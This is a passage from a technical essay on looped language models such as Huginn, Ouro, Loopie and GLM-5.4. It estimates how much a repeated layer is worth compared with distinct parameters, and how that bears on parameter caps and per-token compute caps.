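2. The model fills a second set of vectors, the state s, with random numbers.
3. A learned matrix combines e and s into vectors of the normal width, and the four core layers turn these into a new state.
4. The model repeats step 3 with the new state and the same e, for r passes in total.
5. The exit layers turn the final state into scores for the next token.

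Steps 3 and 4 amount to:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

Here R is the core block. With 32 passes, the eight stored layers give 132 block applications (2 + 4 × 32 + 2).

Geiping and colleagues feed e into every pass because an iterative method usually needs its data at each step. Gradient descent, for example, improves a guess by repeatedly checking it against the data. If the core received e only once, its result would depend on the starting state. The random start also encourages the core to reach the same result from any starting point.

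During training, the program draws the number of passes through the core at random, with an average of about 32. Most draws are below the average, but a few are far above it. The model therefore learns to give usable answers after few or many passes, so the user can choose the number later. To save memory, the program backpropagates through only the last eight passes.

The first two attempts to train the full-size model failed. In the first, the vectors for all tokens became nearly identical and the loss stopped improving. In the second, the core learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one. All 32 passes would still have counted towards a per-token compute cap, although 31 of them did not improve the predictions. In the third attempt, different normalisation and a lower learning rate solved the problem, and the model was trained on 795 billion tokens,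 a large share of them code and mathematics.

### What "equivalent to 50 billion parameters" means

Huginn has about 1.5 billion weights in its core, another 1.5 billion in its entry and exit layers, and 0.5 billion in its embedding. With 32 passes through the core, it uses weights 32 × 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 50 billion times per token. This matches Geiping and colleagues' statement that Huginn can use as much computation as a dense model with 50 billion parameters.

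The claim is about the amount of computation, and Huginn performs far worse than one would expect of a good 50-billion-parameter model. OLMo-2, a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text, scores 61 on MMLU, compared with 31 for Huginn, and solves 66 per cent of the problems on GSM8K, compared with 42 per cent. Huginn stores half as many parameters as the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but is roughly comparable to it and does better at mathematics.

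For training, Geiping and colleagues give a lower equivalent of about 32 billion parameters, probably in part because the backward pass skips most of the loop. Over 795 billion tokens, the formula 6ND gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for 32 billion parameters, 2.4 × 10²³ for 50 billion, and only 1.7 × 10²² for the 3.5 billion stored parameters. Counting looped weights once for each pass through the loop can therefore overstate training compute by more than half when a developer shortens the backward pass. Ignoring the loop causes a much larger error, understating training compute by a factor of nine in this case.

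### Where additional passes help Huginn

To measure the effect of the loop, Geiping and colleagues also trained a model with the same layers that runs the core only once. They trained it on 180 billion tokens and compared it with an early version of Huginn trained on the same number. Scores are percentages. SciQ is a set of science questions that mostly test recall.

| Model | Training tokens | Passes | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | SciQ | MMLU |
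|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass twin | 180 billion | 1 | 2.2 | 27.0 | 37.3 | 73.2 | 24.2 |
| Huginn, early | 180 billion | 32 | 10.2 | 29.2 | 48.8 | 80.6 | 25.6 |
| Huginn, final | 795 billion | 1 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 47.1 | 23.6 |
| Huginn, final | 795 billion | 32 | 42.1 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 93.5 | 31.4 |

With a single pass through the core, the final Huginn model does barely better than guessing on several tests and no better overall than the early version did with a single pass. Almost everything Huginn learned later in training therefore depends on repeating the core.

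Geiping and colleagues conclude that looping helps most on hard tasks such as ARC-Challenge and less on the recall questions in SciQ. The scores only partly support this. Looping added 7.4 points on SciQ and 2.2 on ARC-Challenge, and the ARC-Challenge gain looks larger only when measured against the 25 per cent expected from guessing. GSM8K is better evidence because the score rose almost fivefold, although the early Huginn failed about nine problems in ten. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, but Huginn used roughly nine times as much training compute as its twin, so some of its advantage may come from additional computation in general rather than from looping.

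The number of useful passes varies with the task. On HellaSwag, Huginn comes close to its best score after eight passes, while its scores on GSM8K and the programming tasks in HumanEval keep improving with more. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contains only the question. With one worked example in the prompt, it levels off at around 20 passes, and with 25 to 50 examples, at around 32. Additional passes apparently help the model use additional information in the prompt.

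A per-token compute cap would therefore affect some abilities more than others. At a cap of about 28 billion FLOP per token, enough for eight passes, Huginn would keep nearly all of its ability to complete everyday descriptions but lose part of its ability at mathematics. A parameter cap couldn't limit the two abilities differently in this way, because the weights are the same for any number of passes. An inspector also can't determine FLOP per token from the model file alone, because the operator chooses the number of passes.

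Another test, OpenBookQA, consists of science questions given with or without a relevant fact. Adding the fact raised Huginn's score from 38.2 to 49.2 per cent and narrowed its gap with OLMo-2 from 8 points to about 4, which confirms that Huginn stores fewer facts than OLMo-2. But the gain doesn't show that looped models are especially good at using facts, because Pythia-12b, an older dense model, gained 12.6 points.

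### Ouro: 48 layers, four times

Unlike Huginn, Ouro 2.6B has no separate entry or exit layers, so its loop covers the whole stack. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times Huginn's total. They began with 24 layers and eight passes, but the loss kept jumping, so they reduced the passes to four. They then duplicated the 24 layers to make the 2.6-billion-parameter version, which runs 48 layers four times and so has the same 192 block applications as the original design.

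Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro with dense models from several companies:

| Test or quantity | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 21 billion | about 16 billion | 24 billion |
| Training tokens | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion | 12 trillion |
| MMLU | 74.6 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 55.7 | 53.7 | 49.2 |
| BBH | 80.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.4 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
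| HellaSwag | 79.7 | 79.6 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K | 81.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500 | 90.9 | 62.3 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval | 78.7 | 84.8 | 46.3 |

Gemma 3 12B is the closest match to Ouro in FLOP per token. Ouro has about a fifth of Gemma's parameters but scored higher on 9 of the 12 tests in the full comparison, so computation per token is a better guide to its general performance than parameter count. Ouro also took less compute to train, about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP compared with 8.6 × 10²³ for Gemma, by the formula 6ND with each looped weight counted four times.

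The comparison can't isolate the effect of the loop, though, because the models were trained on different text. Ouro's later training stages included a lot of mathematics and code, and the last also included questions with worked answers. Some of the scores also seem to depend on how the test software reads an answer. For example, the smallest Gemma 3 model solved 41 per cent of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 2 per cent of the much easier problems in GSM8K. Ouro's 29-point lead over Qwen3 8B on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that looping helps.

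Comparing the same trained model at different numbers of passes avoids the problem of different training data. On MMLU, Ouro scored 51.6 after one pass, 67.6 after two, 73.6 after three and 74.6 after four. The one-pass score understates what a dense model of the same size could do, because Ouro was trained to use later passes. Ouro never used more than four passes in the later stages of training, and beyond four its score slowly fell, to 72.2 after eight.

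A version that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned to write out its reasoning depended even more on the number of passes. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it solved 2 per cent of the problems with one pass, 41 per cent with two and about 50 per cent with three or four, but only 24 per cent with eight. An operator therefore can't keep making Ouro more capable by adding passes. For extra depth to be useful, a developer has to train the model for it, as Geiping and colleagues did with random numbers of passes.

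Looping also saves less memory than the parameter count suggests. When a model writes text, it keeps the attention data for earlier tokens in a cache. Each pass through Ouro's layers adds its own set of this data. At two bytes per number, and with keys and values of the model's full width, the cache for 16,384 tokens takes about 26 gigabytes, while the weights take 5. Zhu and colleagues found that the model could keep only the last pass's set while it wrote its answer, which cuts the cache to a quarter of its size. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, this left the GSM8K score almost unchanged at 78.9, while keeping only the first pass's set reduced it to 18.7.

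### One layer twelve times or twelve layers once

To isolate the effect of looping, researchers need models that differ only in whether their layers share weights. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared three kinds of model: k layers run once, the same k layers looped L times, and kL distinct layers run once. The looped model has as many layer weights as the k-layer model and uses the same FLOP per token as the kL-layer model.

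They began with small models and three artificial tasks. The first was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. The second was to find an earlier occurrence of a letter, move to the letter after it, and repeat this up to 32 times. The third was to solve school mathematics problems written in symbols, with answers between 0 and 6.

| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Distinct layers, same depth |
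|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 passes) | 100.0% |
| Following 32 links | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 passes) | 99.6% |
| Symbolic mathematics | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 passes) | 73.2% |

On these tasks one layer's weights were enough, provided the model could use them repeatedly. Saunshi and colleagues explain this with a proof about combining a row of n elements, a generalisation of addition. The first pass combines neighbouring pairs, the second combines pairs of pairs, and so on, doubling the number of elements each position covers. Every pass performs the same operation, so the model needs only one layer, and about log₂ n passes are enough, or five for 32 elements. A similar construction for following links needs ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 passes for p links, or seven for 32 links, though the trained model managed with six.

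Another of their theorems shows that a looped one-layer model can imitate any transformer, but only if its layer is wide enough to hold every distinct layer of the original side by side. If the original has R distinct layers, the looped layer needs R times as many attention heads and a feed-forward part roughly R times as wide. Looping therefore saves storage when a task repeats the same operation, as addition does, but a task that needs 24 different operations still needs weights for all of them. The looped imitation would also do far more arithmetic than the original.

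They also proved that a looped model can in principle reproduce m written steps of another model's chain of thought in m passes, without writing any text. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

### Language models with the same depth

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The full model had 24 distinct layers and about a billion parameters. They tested recall with trivia questions, and reading comprehension with questions about a passage in the prompt. They also tested the models on math word problems and simple reasoning tasks, such as finding b from "a = 1, b = a".

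| Layers stored | Layers run | Recall | Reading comprehension | Word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, all looped twice | 24 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12, middle four looped four times | 24 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4, looped six times | 24 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

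To compare the four kinds of test, they calculated how far looping moves a small model towards the full one:

share of gap closed = (looped − small) / (full − small)

For the model with four stored layers, looping closed 52 per cent of the gap to the full model in recall, 61 per cent in reading comprehension and 77 per cent in word problems. On simple reasoning it closed 133 per cent, so the looped model beat the full model despite storing only a sixth as many layers. Saunshi and colleagues also compared looped and ordinary models at points in training when they predicted text equally well. They did about equally well at recall, but the looped models did better at reading comprehension and mathematics.

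The figures for word problems are less reliable than those for simple reasoning. With 12 stored layers, the gap between the small and the full model was only 2.6 points, so the calculation gives an improbable 282 per cent. Looping the middle layers instead of the whole stack gives 62 per cent with the same number of weights and amount of computation.

Looping also improved recall. It almost quadrupled the recall score with four stored layers, and a model with 12 stored layers came within 0.2 points of the full model when only the middle layers looped. A parameter cap would therefore limit recall less strictly than a simple division between knowledge and reasoning implies. These models were probably far from full, since a model that answers only 11 per cent of trivia questions after one course of training has more likely learned the facts poorly than run out of room for them. Better use of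 the weights can then improve recall even if they can't store any more.

A further experiment kept all 24 layers distinct but added a training penalty that pushed the weights of successive four-layer groups towards one another. The groups ended up with a cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The resulting model predicted text as well as the ordinary one and scored higher on word problems (36.4 against 29.3), simple reasoning (57.2 against 47.5) and, slightly, recall. Some of the benefit of looping therefore comes from repeating similar operations, and a developer can get it without reducing the parameter count. A cap on distinct weights would count all 24 layers of such a model in full, although the groups are nearly copies of one another.

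### Measuring stored facts in bits

Trivia scores depend on both what a model has stored and how well it retrieves it. Zhu and colleagues measured storage more directly. They generated fictional biographies for 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with a gender, birth date, university, major and employer drawn at random. Because the attributes are random, a model has to memorise them rather than infer them, and the number of bits needed to record them is known exactly. They trained small models, with 1 million to 40 million parameters, on every biography 1,000 times. They then used the probability that a model gave to each correct attribute to calculate how many bits it had stored.

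The models could store about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. This is the strongest evidence that a parameter cap limits knowledge, because the models could not reach the answers in this test by reasoning.

A second test required little stored knowledge but many steps. The models had to calculate expressions such as (a × b) + c and give the remainder after division by 23, again without writing anything down. With up to 24 operations, three layers run once answered 11 per cent correctly, and 12 distinct layers answered 35 per cent. Three layers looped four times reached 92 per cent, but six layers looped twice did no better than the 12 distinct layers. All the models had the same limited training, so the difference may reflect how quickly they learned the procedure rather than what they could eventually do.

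In the third test, which combined the two demands, Zhu and colleagues taught models invented facts about people, such as who was whose teacher, and then asked questions that linked three facts. Models with more loops needed fewer example questions before they could answer new ones correctly. The researchers suspect this is because a looped block can return to the same stored facts on every pass, looking up the second after it has found the first. A model with distinct layers has to learn the lookup separately at each depth. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Ouro itself, where extra passes raised MMLU scores more in subjects that call for reasoning than in those that mainly call for facts.

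The controlled tests support the conclusion that repetition helps reasoning more than it helps stored knowledge, but they don't establish how much more in a large model. The capacity result comes from models with at most 40 million parameters. Ouro 2.6B has 65 times as many, and Mistral Large 4 has about 26,000 times as many. The small models were also trained on each fact 1,000 times in uniform sentences, whereas ordinary text may mention an obscure fact only once or twice. Saunshi and colleagues trained language models of up to a billion parameters, but these still had difficulty with simple arithmetic word problems, so the results can't show whether loops help with the long problems that current frontier models solve.

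Huginn and Ouro are larger, but both are still small by current standards, and the uncontrolled comparisons with other companies' models don't show how much a loop would add to a frontier system. Both developers also had trouble keeping training stable. Geiping and colleagues had this trouble only at full size. Their small test models trained well with every kind of normalisation they tried, so the problem may get worse in a frontier model. All these models are also dense, so the experiments didn't test repeating the layers of an MoE, which could combine a very large store of knowledge with many passes over it.

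## What a repeated layer is worth, from small tests to GLM-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra

How far a developer can get around a parameter cap by looping depends on how many distinct layers one layer can replace when it runs several times. Researchers have estimated this number in small models. Companies have begun to offer much larger looped models, and the estimate gives a way to check the companies' claims about them.

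### The exchange rate in small models

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small dense models that each run 20 layers per token. The ordinary models have 20 distinct layers. The looped ones, like Huginn, have two entry layers, two exit layers and a repeated block in the middle, which consists of eight layers run twice, four layers run four times or two layers run eight times. At the same width, all four designs need nearly the same FLOP per token, but the looped ones store only 61, 41 and 31 per cent as many weights as the ordinary one, respectively, excluding the embedding.

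The researchers trained each design at six budgets, from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and at several widths. They then fitted a single law for the loss L of all the models:

L = E + A / (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^α + B / D^β

Here N_once is the number of weights that run once, N_rec the number in the loop, r the number of passes and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ (phi) determines how much extra passes help. If φ were 0, they would add nothing, and if it were 1, a block run r times would be as good as r distinct blocks. The best fit for φ was 0.46, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

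For four passes, the law gives 4^0.46, or about 1.9, so a block of four layers that runs four times is worth about 7.6 distinct layers. With its four entry and exit layers, the whole model is worth about 11.6, although it stores 8 layers and does the arithmetic of 20. Schwethelm and colleagues express the same result in parameters. A looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

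The table applies the law to each design. The last column gives the gap in loss, in nats, between the best looped model and the best ordinary model at the same training budget. A gap of 0.06 nats means the looped model gives the correct next token about 6 per cent less probability on average.

| Passes | Layers stored | Layers run | Distinct blocks the loop is worth | Distinct layers the model is worth | Gap in loss (nats) |
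|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 1.4 | 15.0 | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 1.9 | 11.6 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 0.09–0.12 |

Schwethelm and colleagues summarise each pass as worth roughly half a distinct block, which is right on average for four passes but not in general. By their law, two passes are worth 69 per cent of two distinct blocks, and eight passes are worth 33 per cent of eight. The second pass adds 0.38 of a block, the fourth 0.23 and the eighth about 0.15.

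The two caps therefore give developers opposite incentives on looping. Under a parameter cap of 410 million, a developer who can pay for the computation can loop four times to match the performance of a model 40 per cent larger. Under a per-token compute cap, the same loop wastes more than 40 per cent of the allowance, because a model with a billion distinct weights would use the same FLOP per token and perform better.

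The equivalence holds for models that train on the same number of tokens. If training compute is fixed instead, the best looped model is wider than the best ordinary one, though it still stores fewer weights. The extra width raises its FLOP per token, so it trains on fewer tokens.

The estimate is fairly consistent within the range of the experiment. The smaller budgets alone gave an exponent of 0.44, and the larger ones gave 0.49. A separate set of models that run 18 or 24 layers gave 0.47. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained one ordinary model and one four-pass model on 47 billion tokens, with about 20 times the compute of their largest main budget. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, a gap within the range for smaller models. But Ouro 2.6B took over a thousand times as much training compute as these two models, so applying the estimate to commercial systems is a long extrapolation.

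### How training changes the rate

The exponent varies among looped models, and Schwethelm and colleagues changed it in both directions. First they used a common shortcut, backpropagating through only the last half of the passes through the loop. This saved about 30 per cent of the training compute per token, so the same budget covered more text and the loss went down. But the exponent fell to 0.38, from 0.45 at the four smaller budgets used for this comparison. The early passes apparently learned less because training no longer corrected them directly. Huginn's developers used a more drastic version of this shortcut, backpropagating through 8 of about 32 passes, so its loop may have been weaker than full training would have made it.

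For the second change, Schwethelm and colleagues replaced the matrix that feeds the entry layers' output into each pass with hyperconnections. These carry two parallel versions of each token's vector from pass to pass and learn how to mix them. The change raised the exponent to 0.65, making four passes worth about 2.5 distinct blocks instead of 1.9. At some budgets, the two-pass models matched or beat the ordinary ones. The comparison somewhat favours looping, because hyperconnections can also connect distinct layers but the ordinary models did not get them. Even so, a rate measured with today's methods could understate what looped models will achieve in a few years.

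Looping also affects some abilities more than others, which a single rate for the loss doesn't show. When Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the law separately to different kinds of test, looping worsened factual knowledge and reading comprehension less than it worsened overall loss. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, they found no consistent difference between the designs beyond the variation between training runs. Saunshi and colleagues, however, found a clear advantage for looped models on simple reasoning. Their models used about four times as much training compute as the largest runs of Schwethelm and colleagues, whose models may have been too weak to show the advantage. Schwethelm and colleagues leave open how their exponent relates to reasoning.

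Frey and colleagues (2026) examined the same division between abilities. They compared a model that loops 12 layers three times with one that has 36 distinct layers, testing both on mathematics and everyday knowledge. Both models run 36 layers, but the looped one stores only 12.

### Loopie: a looped mixture of experts

The scaling study covered only dense models. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Loopie, a looped MoE from the company IQuest Research. The larger version, released in July 2026, has 20 billion total and 2 billion active parameters and runs each of its 27 layers twice.

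They designed Loopie in response to an objection to earlier looped models. The objection is that each pass adds to the computation used in training, so a looped model should beat whatever else the developer could have trained with the same resources, as well as an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. On this view, Ouro 2.6B should be compared with a dense model of about 10.4 billion parameters, close to the size of Gemma 3 12B. For Huginn, Gao and colleagues put the equivalent dense model at 112 billion parameters by multiplying all 3.5 billion of Huginn's parameters by 32, but 50 billion is a better figure because only Huginn's core repeats.

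Loopie also runs each layer twice before moving to the next, whereas Ouro repeats the whole stack. When a developer spreads a model over many chips, Loopie's order keeps both runs of a layer on the same chips, so the data doesn't have to travel back to the start. Gao and colleagues compared the two orders in a version of Loopie with 6 billion parameters. Looping the whole stack was slightly better at first, but looping layer by layer overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. Few of the controlled experiments on looping use anywhere near that much text, so some of their conclusions about the best design might not hold with longer training.

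To choose Loopie's size, Gao and colleagues started from an ordinary MoE modelled on Alibaba's Qwen3, with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters:

1. They halved its 48 layers to 24 and ran each one twice, which left the computation per token about the same.
2. Storing half as many layers reduced the memory needed for intermediate results during training, so each chip could process twice as many texts at once.
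3. This made training faster, and they used the time saved to enlarge the model until each training step again took as long as it did for the ordinary MoE.

The final model is 12.5 per cent wider than the ordinary one and has 27 layers instead of 24. Gao and colleagues call the comparison compute-matched, but they matched the models by training time. They estimate that Loopie does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token in its layers as the ordinary one.

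Loopie and the ordinary MoE were each trained on 800 billion tokens and compared by their average score on eight tests. Loopie was behind at first, overtook the ordinary MoE after about 600 billion tokens, and stayed ahead. It also did better in four smaller comparisons, where the ordinary models had 0.15 to 1 billion parameters. The eight tests cover science questions, common sense, reading and general knowledge. None is devoted to mathematics, where other studies suggest looping would help most.

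The exchange rate explains most of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that looped models do worse than ordinary ones with the same training compute. If two passes through a block are worth 1.4 distinct blocks, Loopie's 20 billion parameters are worth about 27.5 billion, close to the ordinary MoE's 30 billion. Since Loopie is also allowed 42 per cent more arithmetic, the law predicts roughly equal performance. The law comes from dense models that loop a whole block, so the agreement could be partly luck, but we needn't suppose that Loopie's loop is far more effective than the others.

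Equal training time is a sensible comparison for a developer who pays for chips by the hour, but a cap would limit parameters or per-token compute instead. A parameter cap of 25 billion would allow Loopie and exclude the ordinary MoE, although Loopie scored higher. Under a per-token compute cap, Loopie would count as the larger model.

### GLM-5.4: 28 layers run twice

Two companies announced commercial looped models in November 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November and stated that the model runs its middle layers three times for every token. Z.ai, a Chinese company, announced its new flagship, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. GLM-5.4 is about 37 times the size of Loopie. Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) quotes both announcements.

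GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once. The model therefore stores 78 layers but performs 106 layer computations per token. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. If GLM-5.4 kept that number, it needs about 109 billion FLOP per token, compared with 80 billion for GLM-5, not counting attention.

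Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by converting a finished base model into a looped one through further training. It chose this method because, as the company acknowledges, looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind ordinary ones with the same budget. Chen and colleagues (2026) tested repeating some layers of a finished model with no retraining, which takes even less computation to set up, and found that the gains shrank as the models got larger.

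The conversion shows that repeating layers isn't straightforward, because a trained layer is suited to inputs like those it received during training. When Z.ai let the second pass overwrite the first one's results, the numbers in the vectors grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike those they were trained on. Z.ai therefore added a gate that controls how much of the new result is written into the vector for each token and each pass. After training, the gate let through all of the second pass's result but only part of the first's, with a larger part on harder tokens.

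Z.ai also avoided most of the extra memory use that Ouro has. The second pass reuses the attention data that the first pass selected from earlier text and stores its own only for a short window, 128 tokens long according to the company's diagram. An additional pass therefore takes little memory, even with a million-token context.

The only controlled evidence that Z.ai published comes from a model of 30 billion parameters with the same architecture. The company compared a looped and an ordinary version with equal parameter counts, using about 10 per cent more total training compute for the looped one. Maier gives the results:

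| Test | What it covers | Ordinary | Looped | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | competition mathematics | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long texts | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic and professional knowledge | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 |
| IFBench | following instructions | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 |

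The looped version gained most in mathematics and science and much less on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge. This fits Z.ai's argument that some tasks need more computation per token rather than more knowledge. The mathematics result is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because the competition has only 30 problems and a gain of 11 points is between three and four problems.

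Ten per cent more compute would not normally bring gains of this size. The content of the additional training matters more, since new text or exercises could improve a model without any loop. The looped version also wrote between 2 and about 15 per cent fewer tokens, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai attributes this to some of the reasoning moving from the written text into the second pass. Maier considers this plausible but points out that the figures can't separate it from other effects of the training. If Z.ai is right, a parameter cap would have permitted a shift from readable to unreadable reasoning.

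### The claim to match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 is comparable in intelligence to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The loop alone can't account for this. At the rate found in small models, two passes make the 28 middle layers equivalent to about 38.5, and the whole model equivalent to 88.5 layers, or about 850 billion parameters. Even if the second pass were as good as 28 new layers, the total would be 106 layers, or just over a trillion parameters. At that best possible rate, the model would need six passes through the middle layers to reach 2 trillion.

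The calculation treats all layers as equally valuable and measures value by how well a model predicts text. A loop could help more on hard problems than on average text, as the 30-billion-parameter test suggests. GLM-5.4 could also outperform larger models because Z.ai trained it better, in which case the comparison with 2 to 3 trillion parameters would reflect the training as much as the loop.

There is little independent evidence on GLM-5.4. The announcement gave no benchmark scores for it, and Z.ai has not released the weights, which it plans to do after further work on safety. In a comparison in Z.ai's developer documentation, GLM-5.4 beat the previous model, GLM-5.3, in 51.1 per cent of cases, tied in 25.7 per cent and lost in 23.1 per cent. The company doesn't give the tasks, the number of cases or the judging method. The comparison would also be weak evidence about looping if the two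 models differ in other ways.

Outside tests have so far been informal. Willison, a programmer who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, found GLM-5.4's drawings similar in quality to those of GLM-5.3. In early coding tests that TechRepublic reported, GLM-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting took about four times as long as a competing model to finish. Z.ai acknowledges that the model can get caught in very long stretches of reflection and self-correction. So the shorter answers seen with the 30-billion-parameter model may not carry over to long tasks, where the larger model can use both more computation per token and more tokens.

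### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Less is public about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026. The technology news site The Information reported, without a named source at OpenAI, that the model uses looped layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but that doesn't settle whether it uses looped layers.

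If Pachocki meant the number of successive layer runs per token, his statement would fit an ordinary stack up to twice as deep as GPT-4's, a stack of GPT-4's depth that runs twice, or one half as deep that runs four times. It would rule out a scaled-up version of Huginn's design, with dozens of passes through a stack as deep as GPT-4's. But OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layer runs. Neither the report nor the statement gives Astra's total parameters or its FLOP per token, the figures needed to apply the two caps.

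Astra's test scores can't show how much a repeated layer is worth, because a high score on difficult mathematics could come from looping, more parameters, better training or a longer chain of thought. Researchers could separate these causes in the studies of small models only because they held the other factors fixed.

### Whether developers can raise the loop count later

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and others worry that developers who adopt loops could later raise the number of passes. Without adding parameters, this would give their models more computation that nobody can read. Those who are less concerned reply that the gains from looping have flattened after only a few passes.

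The table uses GLM-5.4 to illustrate what is at stake. It assumes 40 billion active parameters and applies the exchange rate for small models, so the equivalent sizes are illustrations, not predictions. The FLOP figures exclude attention.

| Passes through the 28 middle layers | Total parameters | Block applications | FLOP per token | Equivalent size without a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 billion | 78 | 80 billion | 750 billion |
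| 2 | 750 billion | 106 | 109 billion | about 850 billion |
| 4 | 750 billion | 162 | 166 billion | about 990 billion |
| 8 | 750 billion | 274 | 281 billion | about 1,180 billion |

A parameter cap of 800 billion would admit all four versions, while a cap of 120 billion FLOP per token would admit only the first two. Going from two passes to eight would multiply the computation by 2.6 but raise the equivalent size by less than 40 per cent. The reply to Greenblatt describes this kind of flattening.

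The reply is strongest for models trained to run a fixed number of passes. Ouro was trained with four passes, and its scores fell when it ran more. The work of Chen and colleagues also suggests that repeating layers without training helps large models less than small ones. An operator who raised the number of passes in GLM-5.4 from two to eight without retraining it would probably get a worse model, because the later layers were not trained to handle the output of the extra passes.

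This is less reassuring because a developer can add loops through further training. Z.ai turned an ordinary model into a looped one after its main training was over, and in the 30-billion-parameter test the looped version took only about 10 per cent more compute in total. A developer could presumably go from two passes to four in a similar way. Huginn's training prepared it for a varying number of passes from the start. Not just anyone can raise the loop count, then, but a developer can do it with far less compute than training a new model would take.

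The evidence of flattening also comes from work on a slightly different question. Gao and colleagues chose two passes for Loopie after comparing small models that run their layers N times with models that store N times as many layers, each trained on 250 billion tokens. The benefit of an additional pass was largest at two. But they were looking for the best use of a training budget, and they say more passes may be useful where computation during use is cheap. A developer at a parameter cap can't store more layers, so additional passes may be worthwhile even at a poor return. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted their law to at most eight passes and describe it as an approximation for the range before the gains run out, so it can't show where the gains end.

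The companies also don't act as if two or three passes were the limit. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Z.ai is studying ways to give difficult tasks more passes than easy ones, and that its next model will be considerably larger, with both more parameters and deeper computation. The added depth could come from more stored layers as well as from more loops. If it comes from loops, an improvement like hyperconnections would make each pass more valuable, and the gains would level off after more passes than measured in current models.

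## Models that spend different amounts of computation on different tokens

Z.ai's plan to give difficult tasks more passes than easy ones would leave a model with no single figure for its computation per token. Some existing models also vary the amount. Their developers reason that most tokens are easy to predict and only a few are hard. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, cites as evidence speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check. The small model reliably gets most of the easy tokens right. A cap on computation per token for such a model has to specify whether it limits the token that uses the most computation, the average token or the whole answer.

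Suppose a looped model stores 2.6 billion weights, like Ouro, but can run them up to eight times per token. Each pass takes about 5.2 billion FLOP. If 90 per cent of tokens stop after one pass and 10 per cent go through all eight, the mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 passes, or 8.8 billion FLOP per token. The maximum is eight passes, or 41.6 billion FLOP.

| Cap | The model's figure | Does it comply? |
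|---|---|---|
| 3 billion total parameters | 2.6 billion | yes |
| Average of 10 billion FLOP per token | 8.8 billion | yes |
| Maximum of 10 billion FLOP per token | 41.6 billion | no |
| 10 trillion FLOP per answer | 8.8 trillion for 1,000 tokens | yes, up to about 1,130 tokens |

A dense model with 4.5 billion parameters uses 9 billion FLOP on every token. It does slightly more arithmetic over a whole answer than the looped model, but it would comply with the maximum cap. Both models comply with the average cap, although the looped model can do more than four times as much unseen computation on a hard token. A budget per answer limits total computation but not how the model distributes it across tokens. The same 10 trillion FLOP would cover 240 tokens at eight passes each. Unlike the other caps, a budget per answer also restricts how much reasoning the model can write out.

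### Mixture-of-Recursions: a router sets the number of passes

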